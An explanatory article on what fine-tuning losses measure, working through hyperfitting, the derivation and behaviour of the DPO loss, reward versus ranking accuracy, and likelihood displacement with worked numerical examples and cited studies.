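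The hyperfitted models did more than copy their training data. Fewer than 2 per cent of their texts shared a run of more than ten tokens with it. When Carlsson and colleagues blocked the models from continuing any five-token sequence from the training passages, the score for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell only from 42.9 to 41.2 per cent.

Still, the finding applies to a narrow setting. Under greedy decoding, base models often repeat the same sentence until the text ends, so hyperfitting had an obvious fault to fix. Sampling fixes much of it without any training. When the test used 128-token texts, the original Llama 8B with sampling scored 50.5 per cent and the hyperfitted one 50.1 per cent, so hyperfitting had an advantage only in the longer texts. The annotators also judged which continuation of a passage they preferred, not whether an assistant answered a question correctly.

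In *Beyond Temperature*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) tried to explain the effect, first considering whether hyperfitting merely makes a model more confident, as a lower temperature would. Lowering the temperature never changes which token ranks first, so greedy output stays as repetitive as before. They measured repetition with the type-token ratio, the number of different tokens in a text divided by its total number of tokens. When they lowered the original TinyLlama's temperature until it was as confident as the hyperfitted version, its ratio was 0.397, almost the same as without the change, compared with 0.684 for the hyperfitted model.

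Hyperfitting must therefore change how the model ranks tokens. In 43 per cent of steps, the hyperfitted model's first choice differed from the original model's. In a smaller sample, about 13 per cent of the tokens it chose had ranked below tenth in the original model.

Li and colleagues then tested whether training had simply made certain words more likely everywhere. They found the 500 tokens whose ranks had risen most and gave them a similar boost in the original model, regardless of context. This made the output worse, so the new ranking seems to depend on the surrounding text. They traced the change in ranking mainly to the model's final layer, and training only the last five layers was enough to reproduce it.

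This explains how hyperfitting breaks loops, but not why people like the resulting text. Li and colleagues measured variety instead of asking human readers. Even a list of random words would have a type-token ratio close to 1, so a high ratio doesn't show that text is good. Li and colleagues also trained for 260 epochs, compared with 20 in the original experiment, so the two sets of models may differ in other ways.

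### Why it matters what stays fixed

The one-epoch and multi-epoch results can both be right. Validation loss falls as a model learns what good answers look like. It rises as the model becomes overconfident and puts too much probability on its own wording, even when greedy decoding would still produce the same text. In the 220 one-epoch runs, overconfidence probably varied little because every model had trained on each example only once, so a lower loss mostly meant that the model had learned more. With more epochs, overconfidence grows and can raise the loss more than further learning lowers it, even while the answers stay as good or improve.

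Loss also depends on the dataset, because some reference answers are harder to predict than others. O'Neill and colleagues estimated the lowest loss that even a very large Qwen model could reach with LoRA, and got 0.07 for support and 0.35 for docs. A loss of 0.4 would be close to that minimum on docs but far above it on support. In their runs, the choice of dataset accounted for 56 to 87 per cent of the variation in final loss, while learning rate and batch size accounted for almost none. A developer who edits or replaces the training data therefore can't tell whether the change helped by comparing the losses on each version's own held-out examples. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the unedited demonstrations gave a lower loss at step 600 than those with dead ends removed (0.625 against 0.644), but also a lower accuracy (48.4 against 50.0 per cent).

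Losses from different model families are also in different units. The loss is an average per token, and each family divides text into tokens in its own way. The support answers averaged 167 tokens for Qwen3 and 129 for Llama, so the two models would have different losses even if they gave a whole answer the same probability. Families differ in their pretraining too, which may make one better at predicting a certain style of text without making it better at the task. The mismatch between loss and grades across the Llama and Qwen families came from only nine models, none of them fine-tuned, so it is a good reason for caution but doesn't establish how large the mismatch is after SFT.

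Loss can still help people choose data before training. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, trained 1,070 models from 12 base models with roughly 7 billion parameters each. They used ten datasets covering general instructions, code, mathematics and older language-processing tasks, and tested the trained models on 12 benchmarks.

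Harada and colleagues measured the perplexity of each training dataset under the base model. For many models and benchmarks, datasets with lower perplexity led to larger improvements. Perplexity predicted improvement better than the length of the examples or the similarity in meaning between the training data and the benchmark. They suggest that a model has less to learn or unlearn when the training text resembles what it has already learned.

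Unlike the validation loss of a fine-tuned model, this perplexity describes how familiar a dataset is to a model that has not yet trained on it, so it cannot show when to stop training or which checkpoint to keep. The relationship also can't hold without limit, since a base model that already predicted every answer perfectly would learn nothing from the data. With only ten datasets, something else could explain part of the pattern. FLAN, a collection of older language-processing tasks, lowered most benchmark scores, while the general instruction sets Alpaca and UltraChat mostly raised them, and these datasets differ in much more than perplexity.

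Harada and colleagues also compared training on 1,000 and 20,000 examples, using three of the base models. The larger sets did not consistently improve accuracy. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, fresh examples lowered the validation loss every time. The studies used different data and tests, but together they suggest that more data can improve a model's predictions of similar examples without improving its scores on general benchmarks.

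## What does the DPO loss measure?

The DPO loss measures how well we can predict which answer the judge preferred from how much the model has changed each answer's probability since preference training began. It doesn't measure how probable the preferred answers are, or whether the model would write them. This follows from how Rafailov and colleagues derived the loss.

### From preferences to a loss

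The derivation begins with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption about how people choose between two things. It supposes that each answer y to a prompt has a hidden quality score, or reward, r(y). The probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B then depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, the judge prefers A half the time. This rises to 73 per cent if A's reward is higher by 1, and 88 per cent if it is higher by 2. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

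The second ingredient is the goal of RLHF, including its penalty for moving away from the reference model. If p(y) is the trained model's probability of answer y and p_ref(y) is the reference model's, RLHF looks for the p that maximises

average r(y) − β × average log(p(y)/p_ref(y))

with both averages taken over answers the trained model writes. The second average is the KL divergence from the reference model. The developers choose β, a positive number that sets the cost of moving away.

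This problem has an exact solution:

p*(y) = p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The ideal model p* multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by Z, the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To prove that p* is the best choice, Rafailov and colleagues rewrite the goal as β log Z, which is constant, minus β times the KL divergence between p and p*. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at p = p*.

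Suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 20 per cent and answer B 80 per cent, and A's reward is 1 higher than B's. With β = 1, the ideal model gives A 40 per cent. With β = 0.5 it gives A 65 per cent, and with β = 0.1 more than 99.9 per cent.

In practice nobody can compute Z, because it is a sum over every text the model could write. DPO gets around this by using the formula in reverse. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the probabilities:

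r(y) = β log(p*(y)/p_ref(y)) + β log Z

Z depends on the prompt but is the same for every answer to it. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the β log Z terms cancel.

DPO then replaces p* with the model in training. The quantity β log(p(y)/p_ref(y)) is the answer's implicit reward, and the reward margin m is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's:

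m = β [log(p(chosen)/p_ref(chosen)) − log(p(rejected)/p_ref(rejected))]

The loss for the pair is −log σ(m). Like the SFT loss, it is a negative log-likelihood, but of the judge's choice between two answers rather than the next token in a text.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) points out that the link between rewards and models is exact only for a "tabular" model, which can set the probability of every answer separately. A real language model uses the same weights for all its answers, so it can match only some of the possible rewards.

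### How β and the margin weight each pair

At each training step, the program computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which to change the weights. For one pair, the step is proportional to

β × σ(−m) × [∇ log p(chosen) − ∇ log p(rejected)]

where ∇ log p is the direction in weight space that raises an answer's log-probability fastest. The bracket pushes towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. Because both answers depend on the same weights, the push can still leave the chosen answer less probable than before.

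The factor σ(−m) controls how much each pair counts. It is 0.88 at a margin of −2, 0.5 at zero, 0.12 at 2 and 0.018 at 4, so training concentrates on pairs with low or negative margins. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this factor could make the model's text degenerate.

A low margin does not necessarily mean that the model prefers the wrong answer, though. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) explains that every pair begins with a margin of zero and a factor of 0.5. A pair for which the reference model strongly favours the rejected answer therefore gets the same initial factor as one it already ranks correctly.

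β determines how far the probabilities must move to produce a given margin. For a margin of 4, the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities has to grow by 40 if β is 0.1, but only by 8 if β is 0.5. With a larger β, the pairs therefore have little further effect on the model after a smaller change, which keeps it closer to its reference. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried 0.01 and 0.1 for ordinary DPO.

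### Why the loss starts at 0.693

DPO normally starts with the trained model as an exact copy of the reference model. Every ratio p(y)/p_ref(y) is then 1, so its logarithm and every margin are 0. Since σ(0) is one half, the loss is −log(1/2) = ln 2, or about 0.693. This starting loss is the same for an excellent model as for one with random weights that produces gibberish.

If the loss later falls to 0.5, the model has changed to fit the preference labels better. The loss doesn't measure how good the model was to begin with, so two developers who start from different SFT models can't tell whose final model is better by comparing their DPO losses, even if they use the same pairs and β.

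A sample training log in Thinking Machines' *dpo guide* has a DPO loss of 0.684 about 8 per cent of the way through a run. The log also lists an NLL of 1.87 on test text. The two numbers can't be compared directly because they have different units. The NLL is an average per token, while the DPO loss is calculated for each pair of answers and depends on how much the probabilities of the two whole answers have changed.

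The same change in log-probability can move the DPO loss much more than the mean NLL. If a 200-token chosen answer gains 20 in log-probability, its mean NLL falls by only 0.1. With β = 0.1, the same gain adds 2 to the margin, which cuts the pair's DPO loss from 0.693 to 0.127 if the rejected answer's log-probability doesn't change.

Losses for different values of β aren't comparable either. The table takes a single trained model in which the chosen answer has gained 40 on the rejected one, and computes the loss with three values of β:

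| β | Reward margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.513 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.018 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.000000002 |

The model and its answers are the same in every row. A developer who tries several values of β and keeps the run with the lowest loss may therefore be choosing a β that lowers the loss without improving the answers.

The lowest possible average loss on new pairs also depends on how consistent the judges are. If judges would pick the same answer 75 per cent of the time on every pair, a model that predicts these odds perfectly still has an average loss of 0.562 on new pairs. A loss of 0.56 could therefore be the best possible on that dataset but poor on one with clearer preferences. The loss can go lower on the training pairs, because the model can fit their individual labels.

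### Two very different models with the same loss

Suppose β is 0.1 and the chosen answer has 100 tokens and a starting log-probability of −60. In the first case, training raises the chosen answer's log-probability by 20 and lowers the rejected answer's by 20. In the second case, training lowers both log-probabilities, the chosen answer's by 10 and the rejected answer's by 50.

| | Case one | Case two |
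|---|---|---|
| Change in log-probability, chosen | +20 | −10 |
| Change in log-probability, rejected | −20 | −50 |
| Implicit reward, chosen | 2 | −1 |
| Implicit reward, rejected | −2 | −5 |
| Reward margin | 4 | 4 |
| DPO loss | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Mean NLL of the chosen answer (0.60 at the start) | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The chosen answer is now about 485 million times as probable as before in case one, and about 22,000 times less probable in case two. The DPO loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on the difference between the two answers' changes in log-probability. In case two, both answers lost probability to other answers, which may be better or worse than either of them, and the loss contains no information about those other answers.

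*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) gives the general rule that multiplying the probabilities of both answers by the same number leaves the margin unchanged. In this example, case two is case one with both probabilities multiplied by e⁻³⁰, or about one ten-trillionth.

Some alternatives to DPO have the same limitation because they apply a different function to the same margin. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) describes two of them. IPO penalises the squared distance between the margin and a fixed target, and SLiC-HF stops penalising a pair once its margin reaches a target. Each would give the same loss in case one as in case two.

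A developer can distinguish them by looking at the two implicit rewards separately. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, this widely used training library logs the average chosen reward, the average rejected reward and the margin during DPO. A negative chosen reward, as in case two, means that the chosen answers have become less probable than they were under the reference model.

Even these logs can be inconsistent. In the Thinking Machines example, the chosen reward minus the rejected reward is 0.0215, but the logged margin is 0.0021, about one tenth of that. This would happen if the program had multiplied by a β of 0.1 twice.

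### Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy

Training logs usually also include reward accuracy, which is easy to mistake for ranking accuracy. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive reward margin, or equivalently a DPO loss below 0.693. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one.

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −80 and the rejected one −60, and after DPO these are −75 and −65. With β = 0.1, the margin is 1 and the loss has dropped to 0.313. The pair counts as correct for reward accuracy because the margin is positive, but as wrong for ranking accuracy because the rejected answer is still about 22,000 times as probable as the chosen one.

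In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) consider ranking accuracy more relevant in practice, because the trained model generates text from its own probabilities, not from their ratio to the reference model's. Reward accuracy is still a fair test of whether the implicit reward has learned to predict the judge's choices.

The starting value of reward accuracy depends on how ties are counted, because the two implicit rewards in every pair are equal before training. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts a tie as half correct, which gives 50 per cent. Hugging Face counts only pairs in which the chosen reward is strictly higher, so the same model should score zero. A steep rise in the first few steps may therefore come partly from breaking ties.

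Comparing the two accuracies can also exaggerate what DPO achieved. *AgenticGen* (2026), which describes a system for making video advertisements, reports that accuracy on its preference pairs rose from 50.2 per cent with SFT to 57.4 per cent with DPO. The SFT figure comes from the probabilities of the answers, but the DPO figure comes from the implicit rewards. The SFT model was probably the reference, in which case it had no useful implicit rewards to test. But without the DPO model's ranking accuracy, readers cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the change of measure.

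An implicit reward may also be a poor guide to preferences unlike those in its training data. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark covering diverse preferences, tested the implicit reward of a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with DPO. The implicit reward picked the preferred answer in 55.4 per cent of pairs, compared with 70.0 per cent for a strong separate reward model of similar size. The two models were trained on different data, so the gap may not be due entirely to the training method.

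### How rarely DPO changed a wrong ranking

Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of well-known tuned models, including Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and Zephyr 7B DPO. On most of the preference datasets, these models ranked fewer than 60 per cent of pairs correctly. The exception was a dataset of synthetic answers, where accuracy reached 95 per cent by one measure.

DPO appeared to have little effect on how accurately models ranked answers. On test pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset of people's choices between chatbot answers, Zephyr ranked 46.2 per cent correctly before DPO and 46.5 per cent after. Another model, Tulu 2 7B, fell from 46.7 to 46.1 per cent. GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, scored 46.0 per cent.

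Scores below 50 per cent are worse than guessing, and answer length is a likely reason. Each additional token lowers the probability of the whole answer, and the chosen answers in such datasets are usually longer. When Chen and colleagues used the average probability per token instead, Zephyr's score after DPO was 50.9 per cent and Tulu's was 51.4.

These models had not necessarily trained on the test pairs, so Chen and colleagues also ran DPO themselves. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on HH-RLHF for five epochs and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. They grouped these by whether the reference model had ranked them correctly and whether the model being trained did.

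The loss fell steadily, mostly because the margins grew on pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly. When the validation loss reached its minimum, DPO had corrected the ranking of fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs that were initially misranked. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, training each model three times, but they used only one dataset.

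### The loss needed to correct a ranking

Chen and colleagues prove how low the loss has to go before a wrongly ranked pair becomes correct. Let c be the reference model's log-probability for the rejected answer minus its log-probability for the chosen one. If c is positive, the reference model ranks the pair wrongly. The trained model ranks the pair correctly exactly when

DPO loss ≤ −log σ(βc)

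This holds because the chosen answer must gain at least c on the rejected one to overcome the reference model's error. The margin is β times that gain, so it must be at least βc, and the loss falls as the margin rises.

With β = 0.1 and c = 20, the margin must reach 2, which requires a loss of 0.127 or less. The pair's loss can therefore fall from 0.693 to 0.13, which would look like excellent progress on a chart, and the rejected answer will still be the more probable one. The threshold falls quickly as c grows:

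| c, with β = 0.1 | Highest loss at which the ranking is correct |
|---|---|
| −20 | 2.127 |
| 0 | 0.693 |
| 20 | 0.127 |
| 50 | 0.0067 |
| 100 | 0.000045 |

The first row is a pair that the reference model already ranks correctly. Its loss could triple during training while the ranking stays correct. An average loss over many pairs therefore can't show how many of them the model ranks correctly.

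The gradient makes large errors harder to correct. Yuan and colleagues call this "premature satisfaction". In their example, β is 1 and the rejected answer's lead in log-probability has shrunk from 3 to 1. The margin is already 2, so the weighting factor has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12, even though the rejected answer is still 2.7 times as probable as the chosen one.

Real pairs can be far more extreme. In one HH-RLHF example, a user asks for fun bath toys. The chosen answer lists about 20 ideas, and the rejected one is a short paragraph that mostly describes a "bath horse". For Pythia, c was 423, so with β = 0.1 the pair's loss would have to fall below a billionth of a billionth to correct the ranking. At the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, the pair's loss averaged 2.2 over three runs, so training had moved the model in the wrong direction on this pair.

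### Would perfect training correct the rankings?

Some wrong rankings would survive even if training worked perfectly. Chen and colleagues show that if a share α of judges prefers the chosen answer, the ideal result of both DPO and RLHF is

p*(chosen)/p*(rejected) = p_ref(chosen)/p_ref(rejected) × (α/(1 − α))^(1/β)

If 75 per cent of judges prefer the chosen answer and β is 0.1, the last factor is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. This raises the chosen answer's log-probability relative to the rejected answer's by about 11, so a pair with c = 20 is still ranked wrongly. If 90 per cent prefer it, the increase is about 22, which is enough to correct the ranking.

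Chen and colleagues applied this formula to a dataset in which four people voted on each pair. Depending on the model, perfect training would typically have given a ranking accuracy of 93 to 99 per cent, while the real models scored 40 to 42 per cent. The ideal figures are probably too high. When all four people agreed, the calculation treated the preference as 99.9 per cent certain, but four people would agree on it about two thirds of the time even if only 90 per cent of people shared it. Still, the gap is too large for this overestimate to explain all of it.

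Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count how often the ideal model would still favour the rejected answer in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. For Llama 3 8B Instruct with β = 0.1, they find that this happens in 45.5 per cent of pairs. That is close to the share of pairs the reference model itself ranks wrongly, because the reward scores they used would shift the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities by only 0.2 on average, while the gap's standard deviation was 47. Reward scores on a larger scale would give a lower figure.

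Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF have different objectives on such pairs. That seems too strong, since the formula above is the same for both methods, and the researchers acknowledge that ideal RLHF would also favour the rejected answer. Their argument does show that proving DPO equivalent to RLHF doesn't guarantee that the model will come to prefer the chosen answers.

A better reference model helps only somewhat. Yuan and colleagues found that even a reference model trained on preferences misranked about 45 per cent of pairs in UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset. In a separate test, they changed the DPO loss so that any pair the reference model misranks starts as a tie, and a positive margin on those pairs always means a correct ranking. Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 55.9 per cent with ordinary DPO to 60.4 per cent, so about 40 per cent of pairs were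 still misranked.

However, a wrong ranking is not always a fault in the model. In another HH-RLHF pair, a user says they will check whether a VPN service is trustworthy. The chosen answer is a long paragraph of further advice, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." For Pythia, c was 458 on this pair. A model can write a long reply almost every time and still give "You're welcome" a higher probability than any particular long reply, because it divides its probability among a huge number of them. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and they note that a model could learn to classify the pairs well without writing good text.

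## Why can preferred answers become less likely during DPO, and does it matter?

Preferred answers can become less likely during DPO because the loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, which can widen while both lose probability. Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). Whether it matters depends largely on which other answers become more likely instead.

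The loss does not restrict where that probability goes. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, A, B and C, and two judgements, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the loss is lowest when the trained model does too. A model that splits its answers evenly between A and B meets this condition, but so does one that gives A and B equally rarely and almost always gives C, which appears in neither judgement.

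### How both answers can fall

Each DPO step follows the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability, g_c, minus that of the rejected answer's, g_r. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives what a small step does to the chosen answer. Its log-probability changes in proportion to

‖g_c‖² − g_c · g_r

The first term directly raises the preferred answer's likelihood. The second is the side effect of lowering the rejected answer's likelihood, and it is large when the two likelihoods depend on the weights in similar ways.

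Suppose a model has only two weights, with g_c = (3, 0) and g_r = (4, 1). The step is then proportional to (−1, −1). It lowers the chosen answer's log-probability by 3 and the rejected answer's by 5, so the gap between them grows by 2.

If the two answers in a pair are identical, their gradients cancel and the pair has no effect. Nearly identical answers are riskier, because a small gain in the margin can come with a much larger change in everything they share. Popular datasets contain many pairs of similar answers. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) quotes one from UltraFeedback in which the chosen answer is "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" and the rejected one is "Dan got coke out of the cooler."

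### When training on "No" produces "Yes"

Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can occur with a single prompt and one-word answers. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. After one epoch of SFT on the preferred words, they ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table shows how far the chosen word's probability fell at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

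| Model | Chosen / rejected | Probability of chosen word | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes / No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", another form of "no" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other forms of "no" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
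| Llama 3 8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "sure" |

The size of a fall in probability doesn't show how much damage it did. The largest fall, from 0.99 to 0.03, was harmless because the probability went to the same word with different capitalisation or a space in front. The smaller fall for "Sure" was worse because some of the probability went to "No".

Razin and colleagues explain why training on "No" and "Never" can make "Yes" more likely by looking at how a model scores words. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, its hidden embedding. Every token in the vocabulary also has a list, its unembedding, and the token's score is the dot product of the two. Training on a one-word pair moves the hidden embedding by the chosen word's unembedding minus the rejected word's. This also raises the score of any other word whose unembedding lines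 up with that difference.

For a simple illustration, suppose the lists have only two numbers, one for how negative a word is and one for how plain it is. "No" minus "Never" is then (−1, 2), which means less negative and plainer. "Yes" fits that description better than "No" does:

| Word | Unembedding | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 1) | 0 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
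| Never | (3, −1) | −5 | 0.10 | 0.0002 |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +4 | 0.05 | 0.76 |

The subtraction mostly cancels what "No" and "Never" have in common, and that common part contains the meaning the developer wanted.

### A score for finding harmful pairs

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H_c is the sum of the hidden embeddings at each token of the chosen answer, and H_r is the same sum for the rejected answer, then

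CHES = H_c · H_r − ‖H_c‖²

This is the gradient condition above with the sign reversed and hidden embeddings in place of gradients. The derivation assumes that training can adjust each embedding freely. That is a considerable simplification, so the score needed testing.

"Unintentional Unalignment" ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. The likelihood of the chosen answers fell further in groups with higher scores, and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other nor the similarity of their final embeddings predicted the falls, so pairs of answers that look alike to a reader aren't necessarily the harmful ones.

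The raw score also depends on the answers' lengths. Current models' hidden embeddings mostly point in similar directions, so a rejected answer that is longer than the chosen one tends to get a high score. Razin and colleagues therefore adjusted for length when they used the score to select data.

### Models that refused less often

Their most worrying experiment used DPO to train models to refuse unsafe requests. They had Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already refused most of the time, each write two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. They ranked refusals above non-refusals and used a separate reward model to break ties.

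DPO lowered both the loss and the refusal rate. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent and Llama's from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, with similar falls on held-out prompts. Nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness, so the drop in refusals wasn't the usual trade-off between safety and usefulness.

For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Those pairs gave no information about whether to refuse, but training on each one made a refusal less likely, and the effect spread to refusals in general. Refusals also fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two non-refusals. The experiment therefore partly shows the effect of poor data, but a developer could easily build such a dataset when improving a model that already behaves fairly well.

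### Why the probability gathers on likely text

Nearly everything else can lose probability as well, which the similarity of the two answers doesn't explain. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) attribute this to what they call the squeezing effect. A training step that pushes one token down raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely token gains most.

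The next table works this out for four words, with the same step size in both cases:

| Word | At the start | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 87% | 48% |
| B | 20% | 9% | 37% |
| C | 9% | 3% | 13% |
| D | 1% | 0.04% | 1.3% |

Lowering the probability of D frees less than one percentage point, yet A gains 17 points, mostly from B and C. If B were the chosen answer, it would have lost more than half its probability. Lowering the probability of A, which was likely to begin with, makes all the other answers more likely.

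This suggests off-policy data is riskier, because the model being trained often assigns low probability to rejected answers written by people or other models, as with D. Its own answers are more like A. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) also traces the effect to rejected answers that are already easy for the model to rule out. It attributes the problem to unrestrained gradients from those answers rather than to preference optimisation itself.

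Ren and Sutherland tracked the probabilities of many kinds of answer while running DPO on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The chosen answers, the rejected answers and rewordings of both all became less likely. To find what became more likely, they took the model's most probable token at each position of the chosen answer. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, so the model became much more confident in its top predictions. These tokens don't form a text that the model would write, because under teacher forcing each one is predicted from the chosen answer's earlier tokens.

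Their counterintuitive remedy was to run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers, so that the rejected ones were no longer improbable when DPO began. Before DPO, this model won 47 per cent of comparisons with one that had the usual SFT. After both models had four epochs of DPO, it won 69 per cent with ChatGPT as the grader and 60 per cent with Claude. After two more epochs, these win rates fell to 67 and 54 per cent.

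### The 3D-properties

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, describe a similar decline in three parts. The rejected answer's probability drops drastically, the training degrades into merely suppressing rejected answers, and probability disperses to answers outside the dataset. They start from the ratio of the loss's two gradients:

(∂L/∂p(rejected)) / (∂L/∂p(chosen)) = −p(chosen)/p(rejected)

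If the chosen answer is 100 times as probable as the rejected one, the loss is 100 times as sensitive to a change in the rejected answer's probability as to an equal change in the chosen answer's. This ratio grows without limit as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero.

The ratio in this argument can't by itself make the chosen answer less likely. The same change in probability is also 100 times as large relative to the rejected answer's own probability, so the two sensitivities are always equal and opposite in log-probabilities, which the DPO loss uses. The chosen answer can fall only because both answers depend on the same weights, and Yan and colleagues do add that the two often have tokens and patterns in common.

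Yan and colleagues built a toy model with four prompts and ten possible answers, two of which never appeared in the preference data. The chosen answers first gained probability, then lost it to the two unseen ones. They describe this as a random spread, whereas the squeezing effect would concentrate probability on text that was already likely. A toy model with only two unseen answers can't show which description fits a real model.

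They also tested whether on-policy data helps, using mathematics problems and two Baichuan 2 models. GPT-4 graded the solutions from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share with full marks:

| Training data | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Both answers on-policy | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Only the rejected answer on-policy | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Only the chosen answer on-policy | 28.3% | 44.5% |
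| Neither on-policy | 26.8% | 46.6% |

The smaller model's results fit the theory well, since off-policy rejected answers did the most harm. The larger model's results don't fit it well, because that model did second best when it had written neither answer.

### Why a fall can accompany improvement

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues argue that developers should expect the chosen answers to become less likely if they first ran SFT on those same answers. Suppose SFT worked perfectly, so that the reference model p_ref gives answers with the same probabilities as the chosen answers in the data. Then, for the trained model p,

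average of log(p(chosen)/p_ref(chosen)) ≈ −KL(p_ref ‖ p)

The average therefore starts at zero and can only go down as the model changes. For example, if half the chosen answers are A and half are B, the reference model gives each a probability of 50 per cent. Suppose A is better, and DPO correctly raises its probability to 80 per cent and lowers B's to 20 per cent. The average log-probability of the chosen answers falls by 0.22, although the model has improved.

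They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models of three sizes and GPT-4 as the grader. As the chosen answers became less likely, the win rate first rose and then declined. They conclude that some drop in likelihood is necessary for improvement under the standard procedure. Their argument doesn't cover every case, though, because Razin and colleagues also found displacement in base models without SFT.

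Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar hump with Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models. Making the chosen answers more likely did not reliably raise the win rate, which they estimated with a reward model. Higher likelihood went with better recall of facts, but output was more varied and answers to new prompts were better when likelihood was slightly lower.

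They suggest watching the model's ten most probable next tokens for signs that the chosen answer's probability has fallen too far. At first, probability usually spreads more evenly over these ten as alternatives catch up with the chosen answer's tokens. If it starts to concentrate again, other tokens may have overtaken those in the chosen answer. A drop in the ten tokens' combined probability is also a warning, because it means the output is becoming more random and may even switch between languages.

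### When is a fall harmless?

A fall in the probability of the chosen answers is harmless if the answers that become more likely are at least as good. That depends partly on how good the chosen answers were. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) imagine a model whose answers usually deserve 9 out of 10, trained on pairs in which the chosen answer deserves 8 and the rejected one 6. Making the chosen answers more likely would make this model worse. The researchers estimate that models weaker than Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote about 80 per cent of UltraFeedback's chosen answers, so a developer training Llama 3 8B Instruct on that dataset should often want the chosen answers to become less likely.

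Whether displacement does harm also depends on how many answers are acceptable. An essay question has many good answers, so a model can shift probability from one wording to another without getting worse. When the only safe reply is a refusal, or the only correct one is "No", there are far fewer good alternatives to gain the probability that the preferred answer loses. Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is often benign in general instruction following, where DPO has a good record.

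Developers can't distinguish these cases by logging the chosen answers' probability, because the log doesn't show which other answers became more likely. They have to generate answers from the model and read or grade them.

### Do the remedies work?

The most common remedy adds the SFT loss on the chosen answer to the DPO loss:

L = L_DPO + λ × NLL(chosen)

The number λ sets the weight of the extra term. According to Shi and colleagues, Meta used such a term for Llama 3.1 and Nvidia used one for its Nemotron models. In the refusal experiment, adding the term kept refusals from falling. But it also pulls the model towards the chosen answers even when its own answers are better.

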